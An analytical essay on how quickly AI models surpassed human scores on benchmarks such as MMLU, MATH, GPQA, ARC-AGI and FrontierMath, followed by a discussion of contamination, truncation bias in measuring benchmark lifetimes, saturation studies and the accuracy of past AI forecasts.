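MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a set of nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school geography to professional law. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released it in September 2020. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and the usual estimate for human experts is 89.8%.

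Google's Gemini Ultra scored 90.0% on MMLU in December 2023, 39 months after the test's release, beating the human expert score by 0.2 points. For each question, it wrote out 32 separate chains of reasoning and took the most common answer if enough of them agreed. It scored 83.7% when it answered once, in the usual way, so the date MMLU fell depends on how Google ran the test. The 0.2-point margin is also small given that Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain an error. MMLU has since stopped separating the best models. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, reports that language models score above 90% in many of MMLU's subjects.

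In March 2021 Hendrycks's group released MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions, each with a final answer that a program can check. The best model got 6.9% right. The researchers also gave a few people 20 of the problems and an hour to solve them by hand. A doctoral student who didn't much like mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. OpenAI's o1 beat the medallist's score in September 2024, 42 months after MATH's release, with 94.8%.

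This human standard is based on one person's 18 correct answers. Somebody who normally solves 80% of such problems would do at least that well about one time in five. The machine's score may partly reflect memorization, because the problems and their solutions had been on the internet for years. OpenAI had also moved 4,500 of the 5,000 official test problems into its training data in 2023, and it measured o1 on the remaining 500. But a model that could only recall answers would not have done well on the newer tests.

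David Rein and colleagues released GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, in November 2023. They designed it so that searching the web would not help much. Specialists in the relevant field scored 65%, while equally qualified people from other fields scored 34%, even with free use of the web and more than half an hour per question. GPT-4 scored 39%. Ten months later, o1 scored 78% on the hardest 198 questions, where specialists recruited by OpenAI scored 69.7%. Google reported 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026.

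### What changed in 2024

OpenAI announced on a single day that one model had passed the human scores on both MATH and GPQA. Until then, laboratories had improved language models mainly by training larger networks on more text. In *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), the mathematical physicist Yang-Hui He lists the changes since then, including training on checkable answers, more computation per question and the use of tools.

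Training on checkable answers is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and adjusts towards whatever earns a reward. The model attempts a problem many times, and a checker marks each attempt. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and two of eight attempts are correct. The average is 0.25, so the correct attempts are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below it. Training then makes the wording of the correct attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these differences. (A widely used version, group relative policy optimisation, also divides the differences by the spread of the scores.) Over many problems, the model picks up habits that lead to correct answers, such as checking a step or abandoning a bad approach, without anyone having to show it how to reason.

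A model trained this way can use more computation on a hard question by writing a longer chain of reasoning, or by answering many times and comparing the results. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning on one puzzle, while a slower mode of the same system used 138,000.

Language models now use tools for tasks they do badly. Yang-Hui He points out that a chatbot of three years ago would more or less guess the seventh digit of 23/145. Today's systems pass the division to a program. They can also write code to test an idea, or use a proof checker such as Lean to verify an argument line by line.

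These methods work best when a program can check the answer. Test makers like such questions because they are easy to mark, and automatic marking also makes them good training material. The speed at which these benchmarks fell is therefore weaker evidence about progress on tasks that can't be marked automatically.

### A puzzle that memory should not solve

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus in November 2019. It was later renamed ARC-AGI, for artificial general intelligence, and the original version is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few example pairs of coloured grids, usually three, then gives a new input grid and asks for its output. In one public task, the input is a black grid with green lines, and the output is the same grid with every black area that the lines completely enclose turned yellow. The solver has to work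 out this rule from the examples and draw the whole output grid, with two attempts allowed.

Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, so he tried to make preparation useless. Each task has its own rule and only a handful of examples, too few for statistical learning, and the official test tasks are secret. The tasks need no language or factual knowledge, only ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting, and inside and outside. Two people who took the secret test scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every task.

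Progress on ARC was slow for five years. In 2020 a contest with $20,000 in prizes drew 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20% of the secret tasks by trying out combinations of hand-written operations on grids. Language models did worse, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024. In 2024 Chollet and the businessman Mike Knoop set up the ARC Prize Foundation, which offered over $1 million in prizes, including a grand prize for reaching 85%. The best entry reached 53.5% by training briefly on each new task's examples before answering.

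On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced results for o3, a then unreleased OpenAI model. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the model's scores on 100 tasks that the public cannot see.

| Attempts per task | Score | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | $26 | 1.3 minutes |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 | 13.8 minutes |

The costs are later estimates based on the price of a similar model. The more expensive run used about 172 times as much computation and scored twelve points higher, but cost nearly a thousand times the roughly $5 per task that a person would charge. Only the cheaper run stayed within ARC Prize's total limit of $10,000. OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on three quarters of the public training tasks. The rules allowed this because the designers published those tasks for practice, but ARC Prize had no version without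 such training to compare it with.

Whether ARC-AGI-1 fell in December 2024 depends on the cost limit. With no limit, a machine passed 85% that month, five years after the benchmark appeared. The grand prize also required a published program that ran cheaply, and nobody won it. No machine matched the human scores of 97% and 98% until early 2026, when Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98% for $0.52 a task, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. At that price, the objection about cost had little force. ARC Prize's *Results* listed the best systems at 98.5% in November 2026.

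### ARC-AGI-2 and the colour code

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same kind of grids as ARC-AGI-1, but its rules take several steps. People need about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. The human score of 100% means that at least two of the people who tried each task solved it, not that a typical person could solve them all.

The 2025 contest gave entrants $50 of computing for 120 tasks, about 42 cents each, and the winner scored 24%. Commercial models had no such limit. Late that year Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 a task, and the company Poetiq raised its score to 54% at $31 a task with a program that made the model revise its answers repeatedly. Claude Fable 5 had scored 89.2% by 9 June 2026, so it took at most 15 months for a model to pass 85%. GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% that November.

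Contamination is a serious objection here. While checking Gemini 3, Chollet and colleagues noticed that its reasoning referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the official ARC colours, but the prompt contained only grids of numbers and never mentioned ARC. The model's training data must have included a lot of ARC material. Even if the secret tasks stayed secret, the test could still leak, because a laboratory can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions by program and train on the correct ones. Few kinds of rule in the test would then be new to the model.

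Chollet and colleagues could not tell whether any of this was deliberate or how many points it added to the scores. The fall of ARC-AGI-2 depends on it more than that of ARC-AGI-1, because by 2025 the format had been public for over five years and several laboratories were reporting ARC scores in their announcements. The machines had certainly learned to solve this kind of puzzle, but it is much less certain that they had learned to handle unfamiliar problems, which is what Chollet set out to test.

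### Two scores for ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid and has a few keys, an undo button and sometimes a pointer, with no explanation of the controls or the goal. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Each game has at least six levels that build on one another. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) set the criterion for success in advance in *ARC-AGI-3*. A machine beats the test when it needs no more moves than people do on games it has never seen, averaged over all the private games. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public. Its baseline is now the median number of moves among the players who finished a level, which leaves out everyone who gave up.

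The best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March. By July the record was 7.8%, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and on 24 July Claude Opus 5 raised it to 30.2%. OpenAI then objected to the test set-up, in which the official software discarded the model's reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that scores tripled when the model could keep its reasoning and condense older parts of the conversation. ARC Prize replied that it used the same neutral set-up for every company to keep the comparison fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

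When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, ARC Prize tested it in two set-ups. In the Standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the Provider Adapter set-up, it uses features built by OpenAI to keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and to condense long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, four of which are below.

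| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Once a model had worked out the rules, it generally needed about as many moves as a person, although ARC Prize had expected machines to need many more even on games they could solve.

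The 99.9% score meets the criterion in the foundation's paper, which counts moves and does not prescribe a set-up. It also matches the human test more closely, since the people who played could remember what they had just been thinking. The 62.7% score is comparable with 7.8% and 30.2%, because all three come from the Standard set-up. Many reports instead compared 99.9% with 7.8%, and TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own had done so. In the Standard set-up, the record doubled in six weeks but was still far below 100%. ARC Prize thinks that a truly general system should manage in that set-up too, and by that stricter test ARC-AGI-3 had still not been beaten in September 2026.

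The written criterion is better for dating the fall because it existed before the result. By that criterion, ARC-AGI-3 stood for less than six months. However, some leakage is possible because ARC Prize ran the test on its "semi-private" games, which pass through the companies' servers. Both of Astra's best runs also cost more than the $10,000 ceiling that ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* applied in July. People received $115 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each one they finished.

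Three companies had scores above 97% by mid-November, led by GPT-6.2 at 100.00%. The list omits the set-up, but its figure of 99.95% for Astra matches the Provider Adapter score. Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, called the result impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* and said nobody yet knew how robust the ability was. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and does not claim that Astra is generally intelligent.

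### FrontierMath and its faulty answers

The research organisation Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in late 2024, with funding from OpenAI. The benchmark's first three tiers hold about 300 problems, from advanced undergraduate to early graduate level. The best model solved 2% at launch, and models reached 10% to 25% within months. Epoch therefore brought thirty mathematicians to Berkeley in May 2025 to write a fourth tier, with problems that a professional might give an experienced postdoctoral researcher.

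Yang-Hui He was one of them, and he reproduces a sample problem by the number theorist Ken Ono. It defines two infinite expressions and picks out a prime number by four conditions. The solver must take a limit that depends on that prime, find an equation that the limit satisfies, and use it to compute an integer of about seventy digits. Every problem ends in a single exact number, which nobody can guess and a program can check at once. But a system can find the number by experiment without being able to prove that it is right.

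The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Yang-Hui He says the best score was about 10% that October and had reached 90%, by Claude Fable, by the summer of 2026. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, 14 months after it opened. Nobody had measured how well people do on Tier 4, so the end point has to be saturation instead of human-level performance.

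Astra achieved that result on a corrected version of the benchmark. Epoch AI (June 2026), in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, published the corrected problems after finding errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Astra solved about 42 of the 43. If a tenth of the official answers had still been wrong, a perfect mathematician could not have scored above 90%. Scores from before and after the correction are therefore not comparable, and some of the apparent jump in 2026 comes from better answer keys.

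OpenAI's access to FrontierMath is unlikely to explain much of the benchmark's fall. Epoch acknowledged in January 2025 that OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions, apart from a set held back for checking, but Anthropic, which did not pay for the collection, reached 90% with Claude Fable. Yang-Hui He's conclusion that AI can now solve a typical well-defined research problem 90% of the time goes too far, because these problems had known answers and had to fit a format that a program can mark. AI solved 10 of the 49 open problems that Epoch collected later.

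### The mathematical olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school pupils, who have two sessions of four and a half hours to prove six theorems, worth seven points each. In 2019 a group of researchers including Daniel Selsam and Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, set the IMO Grand Challenge, which was to build an AI that wins a gold medal. To avoid arguments about marking, their rules gave the machine the problems in Lean's formal language and required proofs that Lean could check within ten minutes. The machine would have the same time as the pupils and get no partial credit, and its code had to be public before the contest.

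| Requirement of 2019 | DeepMind, 2024 | DeepMind and OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score | No, 28 of 42 points (silver) | Yes, 35 of 42 points |
| Proofs that Lean can check | For the algebra and number theory problems | No, proofs in English |
| Same time as the pupils | No, up to three days for a problem | Yes |
| Code public beforehand | No | No |

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and scored exactly the minimum for gold. Five pupils got full marks. The contest's markers graded DeepMind's proofs, while OpenAI hired three former medallists to grade its own. Later that month Harmonic published its system's Lean-checked solutions to five problems. These came closer to meeting the 2019 rules of the IMO Grand Challenge, but none of the three systems had been public before the contest.

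Working from English was in one way harder than the challenge required, because the machines had to interpret the problems themselves. The founders had asked for formal proofs to remove doubts about marking, and the contest's markers largely removed those doubts for DeepMind's result, so July 2025 is a fair date for the gold medal, about six years after the challenge was set. The challenge also required public code, which would have let outsiders rerun the winning system, but none of the 2025 results allowed that.

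The table shows how long each benchmark stood, using the dates argued for above. Where a test had no early score for a leading model, the table uses the first contest result instead.

| Challenge | Counted from | Early score | Pass mark | Fall | Standing time | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 20% (2020) | 85%, at any cost | December 2024 | 61 months | 98.5% (November 2026) |
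| IMO gold medal | 2019 | 28 of 42 (2024) | Gold, without the 2019 rules | July 2025 | About 6 years | 35 of 42 (July 2025) |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 43.9% | 89.8% | December 2023 | 39 months | Above 90% in many subjects (March 2026) |
| MATH | March 2021 | 6.9% | 90% | September 2024 | 42 months | 94.8% (September 2024) |
| GPQA | November 2023 | 39% | 69.7% on the hardest questions | September 2024 | 10 months | 94.3% (February 2026) |
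| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (2025) | 85%, at any cost | June 2026 at the latest | 15 months at most | 95.8% (November 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5% | Saturation, on corrected problems | September 2026 | 14 months | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Below 1% | Human number of moves, with retained reasoning | September 2026 | Under 6 months | 100.00% (November 2026) |

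## Has the time to human-level performance shrunk?

The best-known evidence that machines reach human level sooner than they used to is a chart in *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), a paper that introduced a website for building language tests. Each line on the chart tracks a popular benchmark from an early system's score towards the human score. Kiela and colleagues wrote that machines used to need decades to pass people on a benchmark and now routinely do it within a few years. Kiela and three co-authors updated the chart in 2023 in *Plotting Progress in AI*, a post on the blog of the AI company Contextual AI.

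Benchmarks have different scoring rules, so the chart uses a common scale. The human score is 0, and the best score in the paper that introduced the benchmark is −1. A later score X is plotted at (X − human) ÷ |first − human|, which is its difference from the human score divided by the size of the initial gap. On SuperGLUE, for example, the best initial score was 71.5 and the human score was 89.8, a gap of 18.3 points. Google's T5 scored 88.9, which becomes −0.05, and the first score to pass the human score, 90.3, becomes +0.03.

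This scaling doesn't change the date when a line crosses the human score, but it hides how large the initial gap was. MMLU began 46 points below the human score, yet it starts at −1 on this scale, just like SuperGLUE. A steep line can therefore mean either fast progress or a small initial gap, and only the crossing dates are evidence of how long a benchmark stood.

On the 2021 chart, machines took many years to reach the human score on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Switchboard (telephone calls), but about one year on GLUE. The 2023 post adds that SuperGLUE fell "even faster", which is wrong if that means passing the human score. GLUE lasted 13 months and SuperGLUE 20, or 18 according to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), which cites the makers of a later benchmark, BIG-Bench. The post may be referring to T5, which came within a point of the human score on SuperGLUE after five months. The post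 also notes that the harder tests built next had slightly flatter curves, so the trend was uneven even on its own chart.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has since made a stronger claim, that tests their makers expected to last for years now saturate in months. But the same chapter later says that harder tests often stay useful for "only a few years".

### Why recent falls look quick

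A list of challenges that machines have already met leaves out recent ones that take a long time to meet. A challenge set in 2024 appears on a list made in 2026 only if machines met it within two years, while one set in 1950 could have taken up to 76 years. The average time to meet the challenges on such a list is therefore shorter for recent ones, even if they are no easier than old ones.

Statisticians call this distortion right truncation, a familiar problem early in an epidemic. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, give the example of measuring the time from first symptoms to death using only people who have died. Patients who fell ill last week appear in the data only if they died within days, so the disease seems to kill faster than it does. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand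 infectious disease outbreaks* estimates the average incubation period of COVID-19, from data up to 20 January 2020, at 3.49 days without correction and 4.69 days with it.

To see what truncation does to AI challenges, imagine a world in which nothing ever changes. Every challenge, whatever its age and starting year, has the same chance of falling in the coming year, about 9.5%, which gives an average life of ten years. In 2026 somebody lists the challenges that have fallen and averages their standing times by starting year. Call the average life *m* (here 10 years) and the time between the starting year and the count *c*. The average on the list is then:

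m − c ÷ (e^(c/m) − 1)

where e is about 2.718. For challenges set in 2016, *c* is 10, so the average is 10 − 10 ÷ 1.718, or 4.2 years.

The formula comes from splitting each year's challenges into two groups. By 2026, machines have met 63% of the 2016 challenges, and 37% still stand. In this hypothetical world, a challenge's age doesn't affect its chance of being met, so the remaining challenges will stand for another ten years on average, or 20 in total. All the 2016 challenges together must average ten years, so the 63% already met must average 4.2.

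| Year set | Average standing time of those that fell by 2026 | Share that fell by 2026 | Share that fell within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 10.0 years | Over 99.9% | 18% |
| 1990 | 9.0 years | 97% | 18% |
| 2006 | 6.9 years | 86% | 18% |
| 2016 | 4.2 years | 63% | 18% |
| 2020 | 2.7 years | 45% | 18% |
| 2024 | 1.0 year | 18% | 18% |

The average standing time drops from ten years to one, although machines in this world are getting no better at meeting challenges.

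Sorting the challenges by the year they fell doesn't solve the problem. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* calls this the backward approach, while the forward approach starts from everything that began in the same period. When people set more challenges each year, most of those still standing are young, so the ones that fall are mostly young too. In the imaginary world, the challenges that fall in any given year have an average age of ten years if people set the same number every year. If the number set starts to double every three years, that average drops towards three. Something like this happened between 2015 and 2018, when the creation of language benchmarks sped up sharply, according to *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022).

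### Comparing whole cohorts

The last column of the table gives a sounder comparison. It uses the share of each *cohort*, meaning all the challenges set in the same year or period, that machines met within a fixed time, say two years. Only cohorts that have had the full two years should be included. In the imaginary world this share is 18% for every cohort, which is correct because nothing has changed. If the share rises from cohort to cohort in the real world, machines are meeting challenges sooner.

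The data are hard to get, though the arithmetic is simple. The calculation requires a complete list of the challenges in each cohort, including forgotten ones. Each entry needs a starting date, a criterion stated at the time, and either the date machines met it or a note that the challenge is still open. Nobody seems to have compiled such a list. Statisticians can use the open cases as well, with methods that take more explaining.

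The shared tests and contests whose dates the earlier sections worked out give a crude version.

| Challenges | Set | Fell within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, the ImageNet contest, Winograd schemas | 1992–2011 | 0 of 3 |
| SQuAD 1.1, SQuAD 2.0, GLUE, SuperGLUE | 2016–2019 | 4 of 4 |
| ARC-AGI-1, olympiad gold medal, MMLU, MATH | 2019–2021 | 0 of 4 |
| GPQA, ARC-AGI-2, FrontierMath Tier 4, ARC-AGI-3 | 2023–2026 | 4 of 4 |

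Standing times did not shrink steadily. They fell for the language tests, rose when test makers turned to reasoning and mathematics, and then fell again. The last row also does not follow the rule of waiting the full two years. By December 2026, only GPQA in that row was that old. ARC-AGI-3 had existed for nine months, so it could not have shown a long standing time. The table would also leave out any test from 2025 that machines haven't yet met.

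Another problem is that people remember the tests whose fall drew attention. Even if challenges lasted ten years on average, about 15% would fall within 20 months. Ott and colleagues counted 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision alone. At that rate, more than 500 of them would fall that quickly, giving anyone drawing a chart plenty of steep lines to choose from. However, nobody picked GLUE and SuperGLUE for having fallen fast. They were the leading language tests of their day, and SuperGLUE's designers meant it to last.

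### What the large surveys of benchmarks measured

Ott and colleagues had by far the largest sample. They took it from Papers With Code, a public site where researchers recorded benchmark results, and sorted 1,079 series of record scores by the shape of their curves. The record rose fairly steadily in 460 series, climbed early and then stopped in 378, and stayed flat for a long time before a late jump in 241. They concluded that many benchmarks quickly approach saturation or stagnation, especially in recent years.

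The study's data can't show whether machines now reach human-level performance sooner. Most benchmarks have no human score, so the team measured improvement against the best reported score. A test that researchers abandoned can therefore look the same as one that machines mastered. Only 51% of the benchmarks had results from three or more points in time, and the team estimated that the site held about a third of all record results. They sorted only series of at least five results spanning at least a year. This excludes the cases that matter most to the claim, tests that machines solved within months and researchers then dropped.

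In a newer count, *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) collected 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to advertise their models. At least one model had reached 80% accuracy on 27 of them. Of the other 25, 15 dated from 2025, eight from 2024, and only two from before 2023. Deveci and Ataman interpret this as rapid saturation, with nearly all benchmarks from before 2025 already beaten.

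Deveci and Ataman's own percentages don't support "nearly all". Ten of the unbeaten benchmarks were from before 2025, so even if all 27 beaten ones were too, that makes 27 of 37, or 73%. Most of the unbeaten tests are new, which is to be expected at any rate of progress, because new tests have had the least time to be beaten. It is better evidence that only two of the unbeaten tests are from before 2023. If tests of this kind lasted ten years on average, more old ones should still be unbeaten, unless companies stop reporting the tests their models do badly on. The count therefore suggests that benchmarks are now beaten quickly, but to show that they are beaten faster than before, Deveci and Ataman would have needed a comparable set from an earlier decade.

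### The 2026 saturation study

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, asked a more precise question about 60 text benchmarks, which were between 1 and 114 months old. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores can no longer tell the best models apart. For each one they calculated an index between 0 and 1 in three steps:

1. Take the gap between the best score and the fifth-best score.
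2. Divide it by the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of questions.
3. Square the result, put a minus sign in front, and raise e to that power.

If the top five models have the same score, the index is 1. It falls towards 0 as the gap between their scores grows beyond what chance would produce. If the best model gets 90% on a test of 10,000 questions and the fifth-best gets 88%, the index is 0.82, which is above the researchers' threshold of 0.7 for high saturation.

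By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than 24 months old and 54.5% among those more than 60 months old. The trend is not statistically significant, and the difference amounts to about two benchmarks in a group of twenty. Akhtar and colleagues nevertheless call age and the number of questions the two most consistent predictors of saturation, because age still had an effect in a regression that controlled for the benchmarks' other properties.

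The number of saturated benchmarks depends heavily on a choice in step 2. The researchers treat each benchmark as if it had only the square root of its number of questions, because otherwise a few enormous benchmarks would look hardly saturated. In the example above, that turns 10,000 questions into 100. With all 10,000, the same two scores give an index of practically zero. When the researchers used the full question counts on their data, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. The ranking of the benchmarks changed much less, so the index is better for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many have saturated.

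The index also does not measure how long a test stood before machines reached human level. It includes no human score, and it describes the top of a ranking at one moment, so it gives no date at which a test saturated. A test can also stop being saturated when a new kind of model pulls ahead. The index can be high even when scores are low. If the best five models score between 18% and 20% on those 10,000 questions, the index is 0.88, higher than for models scoring around 90%. Conversely, the researchers list ARC-AGI as unsaturated, although a machine passed the 85% mark on its original version in December 2024.

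If 43% of benchmarks saturate within their first two years and the chance stays the same as they age, at least 75% of those over five years old should be saturated. The researchers found 54.5%. If the index measured whether machines had met a benchmark, this gap would be evidence that they are meeting newer ones much faster. But the index also counts a brand-new test as saturated when every model does equally badly on it, which could produce the same gap.

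### Fields, datasets and general models

Besides truncation, another reason for caution is that the challenges themselves have changed. Early ones were often whole fields of research, as image recognition was in Papert's 1966 project, while recent ones tend to be datasets. Kiela and colleagues avoided mixing the two by charting only benchmarks with scoring rules. Even among shared tests, the time a challenge stood fell from 25 years for Switchboard to five for ImageNet and one for GLUE. But narrow written targets could also be met quickly in earlier decades. Harpy met DARPA's speech goal in five years, though DARPA had chosen a goal it hoped to reach in that time.

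The machines have also changed. Instead of building a program for each task, a company can now run a finished model on a new benchmark the day it comes out. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes the best scores on every major benchmark rising together between 2020 and 2025. The best score so far can never go down, so the interesting part is that they all rose in the same few years. Deveci and Ataman likewise found that a model that improves on one test generally improves on others of the same type.

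General models are one reason standing times have become shorter, because they remove much of the wait before anyone seriously attempts a challenge. The older times include years in which hardly anyone was trying, such as the decades when few people worked on Go. The recent successes are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because one model can meet several challenges, as o1 did with MATH and GPQA.

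### Tests built from what models get wrong

Test makers have also changed how they choose questions. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises them to aim for a score between 0.1% and 10% for the best current models, and considers a test already dead if the top model starts at 80%. It also cites a suggestion from Ofir Press, creator of the programming benchmark SWE-bench, to write questions so hard that a model three times as good would still score zero.

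On Kiela and colleagues' website, people see a model's answers as they write questions for it. In one task, a worker reads a passage and tries to write a statement about it that the model will misjudge. Other people then check the worker's answer. Models that scored above 90% on ordinary tests of this kind scored no higher than 50% on the second and third rounds of questions written this way. By the later rounds, though, workers fooled the model in fewer than one in ten attempts.

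Building a test from questions a model got wrong lowers the starting score more than it raises the difficulty. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and a test maker keeps the 100 it got wrong. The model's score on the new test is 0% by construction. If half of those mistakes were slips that it wouldn't repeat, it will score 50% on the next attempt without having improved. Models can therefore start near zero on a new test and still be close to human-level performance on it.

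Selection can also make tests last longer. If everyone followed Press's advice, standing times would rise even if machines kept improving at the same rate. In chess the target was the world champion, and nobody could adjust it to suit the programs. The makers of a modern benchmark choose how far beyond current models to set the target, and its standing time depends partly on that choice.

Selection probably doesn't fully explain why the most recent tests fell so quickly. SuperGLUE stood for 20 months, though its best initial score was only 18 points below people's. FrontierMath Tier 4 started at about 5% and stood for 14 months, and ARC-AGI-3 started below 1% and stood for less than six. Points on different tests aren't equivalent, so these numbers don't measure how fast machines improved. Still, it would be odd for tests that start so much lower to fall sooner if machines were improving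 no faster than before.

### How much of the shrinkage survives

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) looks for a speed-up without using the lifetimes of tests. It tracks four measures of ability over the past few years: a combination of many benchmarks, the length of task that a model can finish with a 50% success rate, mathematics, and a set of unusual programming problems called WeirdML. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months of results, which were not used in the fitting. On three of the four measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the models before them. The reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the earlier models.

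WeirdML showed no speed-up. It gives a model only five attempts and no tools, and Epoch had just one year of results from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect. Epoch also points out that the three measures that did show a speed-up are mostly about programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically, so the speed-up may be less general than it looks.

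The best-supported part of the shrinkage is in shared tests. Machines took between five and 25 years to reach human-level performance on those set before about 2012, but less than four years on most of those set since 2016. Truncation can't have caused this drop. SQuAD 1.1 had been out for more than ten years by December 2026, so it could have lasted that long, but machines reached human-level performance on it after 19 months. The evidence is still only a handful of famous tests, and much of the progress on the four language tests among them came from a single invention, pretraining.

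The evidence for a further drop since 2023 is weaker, because most tests that new have not existed long enough to show a long time to human-level performance. Epoch's result makes a real speed-up likely for mathematics and programming. For other skills, the short times of recent tests are very weak evidence until someone also counts the tests from the same years on which machines have not yet reached human level.

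## How well did forecasters predict the dates?

The forecasts by Simon, Levy and Coulom included some dates that were too early and some that were too late. A collection of forecasts is a fairer test than a few famous ones, as long as the collector does not choose them for being right or wrong. To build such collections, researchers have searched old publications for predictions, surveyed their colleagues and run forecasting contests.

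### Twenty years away, whatever the year

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, meaning a machine about as capable as a person at mental work in general. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. Of the 62 predictions classed as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern.

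If forecasters in 1970 say 1990 and forecasters in 1990 say 2010, we learn very little from their dates about when the machine will arrive. Forecasters who were tracking progress would keep roughly the same date as it drew nearer. Armstrong and Sotala were not surprised by the result, because experts judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right, and people who predict human-level AI get no such feedback. The pair also tested the popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

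Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than on a model or an argument. Several people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed the error and attributed it to a misunderstanding about how he had coded the data.

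Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by who had made them. The share that put human-level AI 10 to 25 years ahead was 27% for AI researchers, 54% for the smaller group working specifically on general AI, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. After the correction, forecasters still tend to favor a date about two decades away, though the data are sparse. The corrected data do not support the claim that experts forecast just like everyone else.

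### Thirty-two dated milestones

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers, and 352 replied. Human-level AI is too vague to score, so she also asked about 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, writing a high-school history essay and beating the best humans at the video game Angry Birds. The researchers estimated how many years it would take for each task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

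Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, scored the answers in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. Because the definition included a one-year allowance, its analyst used the predictions for 5.5 years. The researchers had expected about nine milestones to be reached by then, and he judged that ten had been.

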